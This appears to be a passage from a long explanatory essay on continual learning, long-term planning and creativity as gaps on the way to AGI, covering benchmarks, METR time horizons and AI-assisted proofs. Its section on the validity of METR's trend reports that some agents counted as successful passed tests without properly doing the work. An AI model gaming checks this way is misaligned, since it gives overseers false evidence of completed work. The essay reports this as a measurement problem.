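The method's main weakness is how it estimates each weight's importance. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues disturbed weights that the method had rated as irrelevant to a game, the network still played worse. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a study with the same title and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning on new tasks.

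### Forgetting in language models

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied nearly the simplest kind of continual learning. They taught small language models twenty invented facts, one after another (for example, that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C). After the twentieth, they tested the models on the first nineteen.

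The result depended heavily on the training material. A model with four billion weights answered only 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly after being trained repeatedly on the same sentence. It got 46% right when trained instead on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. For comparison, the original model answered 91% acceptably when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

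Retention depended on how the later facts were taught. In a separate experiment, a fact survived training on ten later facts about 46% of the time if that training used varied examples, and about 8% of the time if it used repetition. The method used to teach the fact itself made no clear difference. This fits the two-weight example, in which training on task B damages performance on task A.

The models also retained traces of the facts they seemed to have forgotten. Repetition training had raised the probability a model gave to the sentence stating each fact, and 69% of that increase typically remained even when the model failed every question about the fact. So some of what looks like forgetting is a failure to use what is still in the weights, which may be easier to repair. Still, a model that can use fewer than half of nineteen one-sentence facts has learned far less than a new employee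 does in a first week, though much larger models might do better.

### Long context, notes, retraining and added modules

Developers mostly work around the problem. The table compares the usual substitutes with continual learning in Hassabis's sense.

| Method | How it works | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The whole history stays in the model's input | Exact details, and all the old skills | Everything, once the session ends or the window is full; long inputs are also expensive |
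| Notes and retrieval | The system saves text and later looks up the relevant parts | Facts, across many sessions | Anything nobody wrote down or that the search misses, including skills that are hard to put into words |
| Periodic retraining | The developer trains a new model on old and new data together | Old skills and recent public knowledge | Time and money, and usually what happened in one user's office |
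| Small added modules | The developer trains a few extra weights and freezes the rest | The original model, which returns if someone removes the module | Capacity; modules for different tasks don't automatically combine |

Patel (2025), in an essay on his AI forecasts, gave an example of how notes fail. He used Claude Code, a programming assistant that periodically condenses a long session into a summary. It would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

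*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such systems gain from experience. In one of its six tasks, an AI agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusingly named tables, and scores higher if it makes fewer searches. An agent that learns how the tables work should need fewer searches over time. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

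They ran each system with its earlier experience and again without it, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The formula counts only improvement, so a strong model gets no credit for what it could already do.

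The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history left in its context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes, and the most expensive memory system gained 8.6%. Agents often generalized from too little evidence or kept a wrong belief after feedback had contradicted it. The models were from the first half of 2026, and none of the systems changed its weights.

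*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, including some that change the weights, on one small language model. The model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. One method that only rewrites the model's instructions raised the model's accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. So freezing the weights doesn't prevent forgetting if the instructions keep changing. Only one method finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks, and it trained the weights using the model's previous version as a teacher.

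Methods that learn from a teacher did worse when facts changed. The experiment used batches of 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and these methods had trouble replacing the outdated ones, probably because a pull towards the model's previous version preserves accurate and outdated information equally. Reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the feedback. A system that learns for years would need to keep accurate information, replace outdated information, and identify which is which.

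### Test-time training

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) describes a language model that updates its weights while it reads. An ordinary transformer looks back over all the earlier text for every new token, so each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. People don't do this; someone who attended a lecture years ago may still understand the subject after forgetting every sentence.

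Their model can look back over only about 8,000 tokens. To make use of anything earlier, it trains on the text as it goes. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, it adjusts some of its weights, much as in ordinary training:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it slightly improves the model's predictions for that text. The model does this about 128 times in a text of 128,000 tokens.

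Tandon and colleagues also changed the training before release. Training normally optimizes a model's weights to predict text well without further changes. They instead optimized the weights to predict well after the model had adjusted them while reading. In a small trial, reading-time updates barely helped without this preparation. To guard against forgetting, they let the model update only the last quarter of the network while reading, and gave each block there a second, fixed layer to hold older knowledge.

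The model had three billion weights. On 128,000 tokens of text, it predicted slightly better than a transformer that could look back at the whole text, and it was 2.7 times as fast. This is an advance in handling long documents, and the weights do change after release, but the model learns only about the text it is reading. To get what Hassabis wants, a developer would have to save the changed weights and keep training them for months, and would then face the old problems of forgetting and testing.

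### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. In a transformer, the part that uses the context responds to every token, while the layers that store knowledge never change after training, and no part changes at a rate in between.

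Their design, Hope, replaces the storage layers with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while slow blocks change rarely and retain information longer. If a fast block loses something useful, a slower one may still have it and can pass it back.

In the experiment closest to continual learning, models had to learn Manchu and Kalamang from material in their context and translate phrases into English. When an ordinary model learned one language after the other, its performance fell to roughly its level without the material. In the same test, Hope with three extra memory levels almost matched the ordinary model's performance when it learned each language separately.

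With 1.3 billion weights, Hope also beat a standard transformer on a set of language and common-sense tasks, averaging 58.0% against 53.4%. The multi-speed memory doesn't seem to explain most of that lead, since removing it lowered Hope's reasoning score only from 58.1% to 57.3%. Transformers were still better at finding exact details. On one test of extracting facts from documents, they scored 67.3% and Hope scored 41.9%.

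These models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the experiments covered a few tasks or one long text. Behrouz and colleagues point out that what a model learns through test-time training is lost when the context is gone. Hope is meant to pass such knowledge on to slower, more permanent blocks, but results from two languages can't show whether it would retain a year's worth of work.

### Systems already in use

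Continual learning already works in some factories. Feuerriegel's *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. Bosch introduced 25 new product configurations over five years and couldn't keep all the old sensor data for retraining. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a commercial version, an MVTec feature that lets image-recognition software adapt to changes on a production line.

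Factories avoid most of the difficulties described above because the task stays much the same, the company owns the data, and it soon finds out whether a prediction was right. A general assistant has none of these advantages. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), a large test of AI agents doing office work alongside people, still found continual learning to be a key challenge for them.

### Does AI need it to replace workers?

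Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was the main reason companies couldn't replace staff with AI. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. A person who started at that level would improve with practice, but the models didn't, and they lost whatever they had picked up about his taste when the session ended.

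He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes got. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Dario Amodei disagreed in an interview that Patel published in February 2026. He granted that models need far more training data than people do, but said that once trained, they learn and adapt very well within a context of a million tokens. He saw this as somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, points out that companies replace their models about every two months, so lessons learned on the job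 would have to carry over to each new model. Frequent replacement also makes learning on the job less necessary, since each new model has recent knowledge and better skills.

In the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, plain long context beat the special memory systems but captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. Amodei can cite the first result and Patel the second.

Patel made a cleverer argument in December 2025, which *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces. AI companies were paying for elaborate training in particular programs, such as Excel. He argued that this was a waste of money if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. But the money could be well spent either way, because a company that trains a model to use Excel can copy the result to millions of users, which is cheaper than having every copy learn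 separately.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that models and humans differ only in degree in how they learn. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. He argued that models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Hassabis also made this last point in New Delhi, saying that the brain "doesn't need the entire internet to learn", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*. If Greenblatt is right, steady improvement could close the gap without a breakthrough. He also thought that ordinary additional training would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use.

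The two sides are partly answering different questions. Amodei's claim is mainly about usefulness, and a frozen model could be extremely useful. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, including lifelong learning. But it concerns what a system can do, not how, so if a frozen model with good notes kept improving at a job for years, he would have little reason to say that it couldn't learn.

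### What would settle it

The most direct test would be to give the same job to new employees and AI agents for six months and compare how much each group improves. An employee who reads or hears 5,000 words an hour would take in about five million words in that time, several times what a million-token context window can hold, even without counting what the employee sees. Amodei would be right if agents with frozen weights still kept pace with the employees, and Patel would be right if the agents improved for a week and then levelled off as their context filled up.

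An easier test is to repeat the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues with each new generation of models. If the gain rises steadily, that would suggest that no new method is necessary. The first results don't show a rise. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, compared with 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, but this is only one comparison and the margins of error overlap.

In December 2025 Patel predicted that a laboratory would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. By November 2026 he had shortened his overall forecast.

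In a comment on Patel's June essay, a co-author of *AI 2027* argued for a shorter wait. He put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be doing much of the research by then. He pictured a clumsy start, with developers training a model on its recent work every week and later every day. Greenblatt likewise thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets up a test of whether AI agents that run machine-learning experiments get better from one project to the next. If they can do the research without learning from it, the lack of continual learning may not delay AGI by much.

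## Long-term planning

In New Delhi, Hassabis listed planning as the second gap. He said current systems "can plan over the short term", but for planning over years "they don't really have that capability at the moment", according to The Tribune. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person five hours. By November, the task length had risen to about a working week. That is still far from years, but if growth continued at the same pace, it would reach a year's work in 2028.

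### Making a plan, keeping to it and changing it

Planning over years involves several abilities, and a system could have one without the others. A doctor who runs a five-year drug trial has to make a plan, working out in advance that recruiting patients will take a year and that the laboratory must be ready before they arrive. The doctor then has to carry it out consistently, so that the team takes the same measurements in the fourth year as in the first. If a rival drug succeeds in the second year, the original question may no longer be worth answering, and the doctor would have to change the goal to avoid wasting the remaining three years.

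A chatbot can write a plausible five-year plan in seconds, but the plan's quality is hard to judge until someone follows it. Most of the evidence is therefore about how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Much less of it is about whether they change their goals when they should.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, all of which have to succeed, and that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of finishing is

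0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance on a task ten times as long:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that makes one error per task on average has about a 37% chance of completing a task without any. If it made a tenth as many errors per step, it could do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether agents fail at a steady rate, the way radioactive atoms decay. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, gives METR's figures for one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. With a steady failure rate, the 80% figure would be about 18 minutes,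 which is close to the reported 20.

But real tasks are usually more forgiving than this, because an agent can notice a mistake and go back. Checking can also do harm if the agent "corrects" something that was right. The error rate that remains after checking is

remaining error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

where e is the original error rate per step, c is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and s is the share of correct steps that it spoils. If e is 1%, c is 90% and s is zero, the remaining error rate is 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the agent also spoils 1% of its correct steps, the chance falls to about 33%, so it would have done better not to check at all.

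Both effects occur in practice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, named the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons AI agents could do longer tasks than before. However, *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites evidence that asking models to reconsider can turn correct answers into wrong ones. It also describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, at least in models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning on, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3, stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

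### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four-step method.

1. Skilled people attempt each task while METR times them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that reduces the effect of one very slow person.
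2. An AI agent attempts each task, normally six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The formula for the curve is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

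Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β determines how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Suppose an agent's odds are even on four-hour tasks and halve with each doubling. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1, an 80% chance of success, on one-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

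The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips cannot explain a task that an agent fails every time, so compounding error only partly explains why agents fail.

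### From hours to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later grew faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Time horizons grew faster in 2026 than even some close observers expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model properly. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

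On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In March 2025, METR had forecast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents would manage a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years if the trend held. Astra reached that length in a year and a half on the kind of task METR uses.

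### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's original tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check. Most jobs are messier, because they involve other people and someone has to work out what the goal is. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would.

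The November update included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, according to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

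Agents working without human help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks from OpenAI's own research, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for unaided work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

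The gap is even wider at 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for real work were 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

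### Long runs and teams of agents

A simulation can test months of an agent's work in a few hours. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending-machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was easy, and the best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some of these, the model forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, then became absorbed in an imaginary crisis and seldom recovered. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory does not seem to have caused them. The models tested are long out of date, but a system planning over years would have to avoid the same drift.

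By 2026 developers were using agents for real work lasting days. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek reports in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, so the system is little evidence that agents can revise their own long-term goals.

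OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, but a large total of agent hours does not by itself show long-term planning. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different workers could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A team of agents would show long-term planning only if its later work depended on its earlier work in the same way.

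### When would an agent complete a year's work?

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from a working week is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) ≈ 5.6

At 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach a year in May 2028, about 20 months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The calculation starts from the release because METR plots each model at its release date. The table repeats it from the same date with slower doubling times and with the shorter horizons for real work at OpenAI.

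| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | May 2028 | December 2029 | April 2032 |
| 3 hours (OpenAI research, about 50% without help) | June 2029 | February 2032 | January 2036 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real work, 80% success) | July 2030 | March 2034 | July 2039 |

The doubling time affects the dates in the table much more than the exact starting point does. If METR's horizon for Astra were twice the true value, the first date would move by only 3.6 months. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 12 would move it by almost four years.

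Hassabis's February forecast put AGI between 2031 and 2034. The horizon on METR's tasks would reach a year in that period only if its doubling time lengthened to between 9.5 and 16 months. If the horizon on real work doubled every seven months, the old pace, it would reach a year in 2032 or 2034. His range was therefore reasonable for someone who expected messy work to improve at the pace of the early 2020s, but too late for someone who trusts the recent trend on METR's tasks. His October forecast of 2028 to 2029 fits that trend well, although an AI with a 50% chance of finishing a year-long software project would still fall far short of his definition of AGI.

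### Is it reasonable to extend the trend?

One reason to doubt that this trend will continue is that it may have depended on developers expanding reinforcement learning faster than they can sustain. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November, though it could still come in 2027. Growth could also speed up, as METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests.

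Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which supports extrapolating from today's horizons. But nobody can know from these tasks whether the pattern continues for tasks that take between a week and a year.

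The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR used an expert's value for 29% of those tasks because it had no valid timings, and Faisal reports that most times in the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

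According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agent had passed the test without properly doing the work. METR checks for this, but the problem is likely to get worse as tasks become too long for anyone to review every step.

Naam's objection is more serious, because the gap between benchmark and workplace horizons has been growing. Faisal reports that it roughly tripled between June and November. Critics have replied that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible, which could matter a lot when the threshold is 80% reliability. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach it. Impossible tasks could explain why the workplace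 horizons are so short, but not why the gap has widened, unless staff have also started to delegate harder or vaguer tasks. They may have, since people tend to attempt more ambitious work with better tools.

The hardest problem in training AI to plan over years may be the lack of practice. Reinforcement learning depends on quick feedback, but a five-year plan takes five years to produce a result, and by then it is hard to tell which decision was responsible. Developers can train agents in simulations or reward them for reaching milestones, which may be enough for a software project, where each part either works or doesn't. These methods are less promising for a drug trial or a new line of research, where a team can reach every milestone and still discover at the end that it chose the wrong goal.

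## Creativity: solving problems and posing new ones

Choosing the right goal is part of what scientists call taste. According to the Indian Institute of Science, Hassabis said in Bengaluru that taste is a mixture of intuition and creativity, and that it separates great scientists from good ones. He also listed "true creativity" among the things AI lacks. Since then, AI has settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But people had posed all of those problems, and Hassabis had already said that posing problems is harder than solving them.

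### Move 37, proofs and the invention of Go

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. It was so unusual that commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to check, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only the most promising lines of play. Move 37 was new, but the rules of Go and what counted as winning were already settled.

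A mathematician may need a very original idea to prove a conjecture, but somebody else has already decided what to look for and why it matters. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis asked whether an AI system could go further and invent "a game as elegant as Go", or come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He considered coming up with such a conjecture "much more difficult" than solving a hard problem.

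His account of which problems suit today's AI helps to explain why. He looks for problems with an enormous number of possible combinations, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Winning a game and finding a proof that a computer can check are clear objectives, but nobody has agreed on how to score the elegance of a game or the importance of a question.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

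Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, divided creativity differently in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, such as a musical style or a branch of mathematics. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

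Move 37 was exploratory. Inventing Go seems transformational, though a designer might also get a good new game by combining parts of old ones. Working on someone else's problem can also change the rules. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's axiom about parallel lines from his other axioms, and in the nineteenth century this work led to new geometries in which the axiom is false.

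Boden's three categories describe how far an idea departs from existing ones, but Hassabis cares about who chose the question. A machine could therefore be creative in all three senses and still fall short of what he wants.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof's originality is easier to judge than that of the later results because nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified it and commented on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

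Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

A grid gives more pairs if one measures a different distance. If its squares have sides of length 1, each point away from the edges has 12 neighbours at distance 5, compared with four at distance 1. Four of the 12 are five steps away along a grid line, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the perpendicular direction, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns every distance of 5 into 1, which gives almost 6n pairs.

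Larger grids allow still better choices, but the gain is slow. Erdős's method gives about

n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grew, and most experts agreed.

The model proved that some arrangements can. For infinitely many values of n, they give at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, the number of points must grow by a factor of about 10⁷¹ for the number of neighbours per point to grow tenfold. Such an arrangement is far too large to draw, but because δ is fixed, 1 + δ eventually exceeds an exponent that falls toward 1 as n grows.

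### What was new in the proof

Mathematicians can treat each grid point as a single number, a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists know many more complicated number systems of this kind. The natural way to try to improve on Erdős's grid is to pick one of them and take more and more of its points. Sawin explained that this looks hopeless because it gives Erdős's rate again.

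The model kept the size of the region fixed and made the number system more and more complicated. The points of such a system form a regular lattice in a space made up of f separate planes, and f grows with the complexity of the system. Some steps from one lattice point to another have length exactly 1 in all f planes. Keeping only the first plane gives a flat arrangement of points in which those steps still have length 1.

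With well-chosen number systems, there are at most Aᶠ points and at least ½ × Bᶠ pairs one unit apart, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. Because B is larger, it equals A^(1 + ε) for some fixed ε above zero. Therefore

pairs ≥ ½ × Bᶠ = ½ × (Aᶠ)^(1 + ε) ≥ ½ × (number of points)^(1 + ε)

As f grows, so does the number of points, and the factor of ½ stops mattering. But ε stays the same, which contradicts the conjecture.

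The lattice usually gets sparser as the number system becomes more complicated, which would spoil the constants. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of systems that avoid this, and others had since used them to design codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. The new idea was to let the complexity grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

In Boden's terms, this is a combination of distant fields, followed by skilful exploration. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, thought the proof showed that AI could have "original ingenious ideas".

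People chose the problem, since OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's questions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that nobody intervened after that. People then used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

### How many hints would an expert have needed?

Gowers had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős right. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved the next day to learn that the model had found a counterexample. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things.

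He suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest useful set of hints is k bits long, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

The first term doubles with each extra bit because an expert without the hints would have twice as many combinations to try. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample", which takes only one bit, although Gowers would give it extra weight because it goes against what experts believed. He guessed that the full set of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the set for the proof by which Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly settled a related Erdős problem. He said he was "speculating wildly".

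The first hint is also a judgement about which question to ask. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believed that the same group could have found the counterexample with similar effort, but that nobody had a reason to look for one. Shankar noticed that the model had spent most of its reasoning trying to disprove the conjecture. That could be a sign of good taste, or it could be because a model has time to try unlikely ideas, as Gowers and Thomas Bloom both suggested. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and had thought of increasing the complexity, but found the prospect "very scary".

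### Four more famous problems

The Jacobian conjecture goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new position using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space near each point. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that if the determinant is never zero, one can undo the map near any given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the map as a whole.

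In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place, so the map can't be undone. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Claude Fable with work leading to the map. That credit doesn't establish how much Alpöge guided it. The answer is very quick to check, but Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find it by brute force.

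In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof uses a completely new construction. This is stronger evidence of originality than anyone offered for the unit distance proof.

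An internal OpenAI model also constructed "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, in papers dated 4 December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes them as spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that no such spaces exist. The spheres are new mathematical objects, but topologists had been asking for decades whether they exist. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff guided this work or the October proof.

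The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced on 20 November came closest to Hassabis's own example. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge worked with Claude and published 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

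Alpöge guided this work much more than anyone guided the unit distance proof. In a statement Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he said, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested how long one crucial chain of operations should be, a choice he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

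Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have solved the hypothesis alone. An earlier attempt partly supports him. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to solve the hypothesis, and that Claude had failed but found a different new result. Nobody had asked for that result, so in a small way Claude had gone beyond the question it was given.

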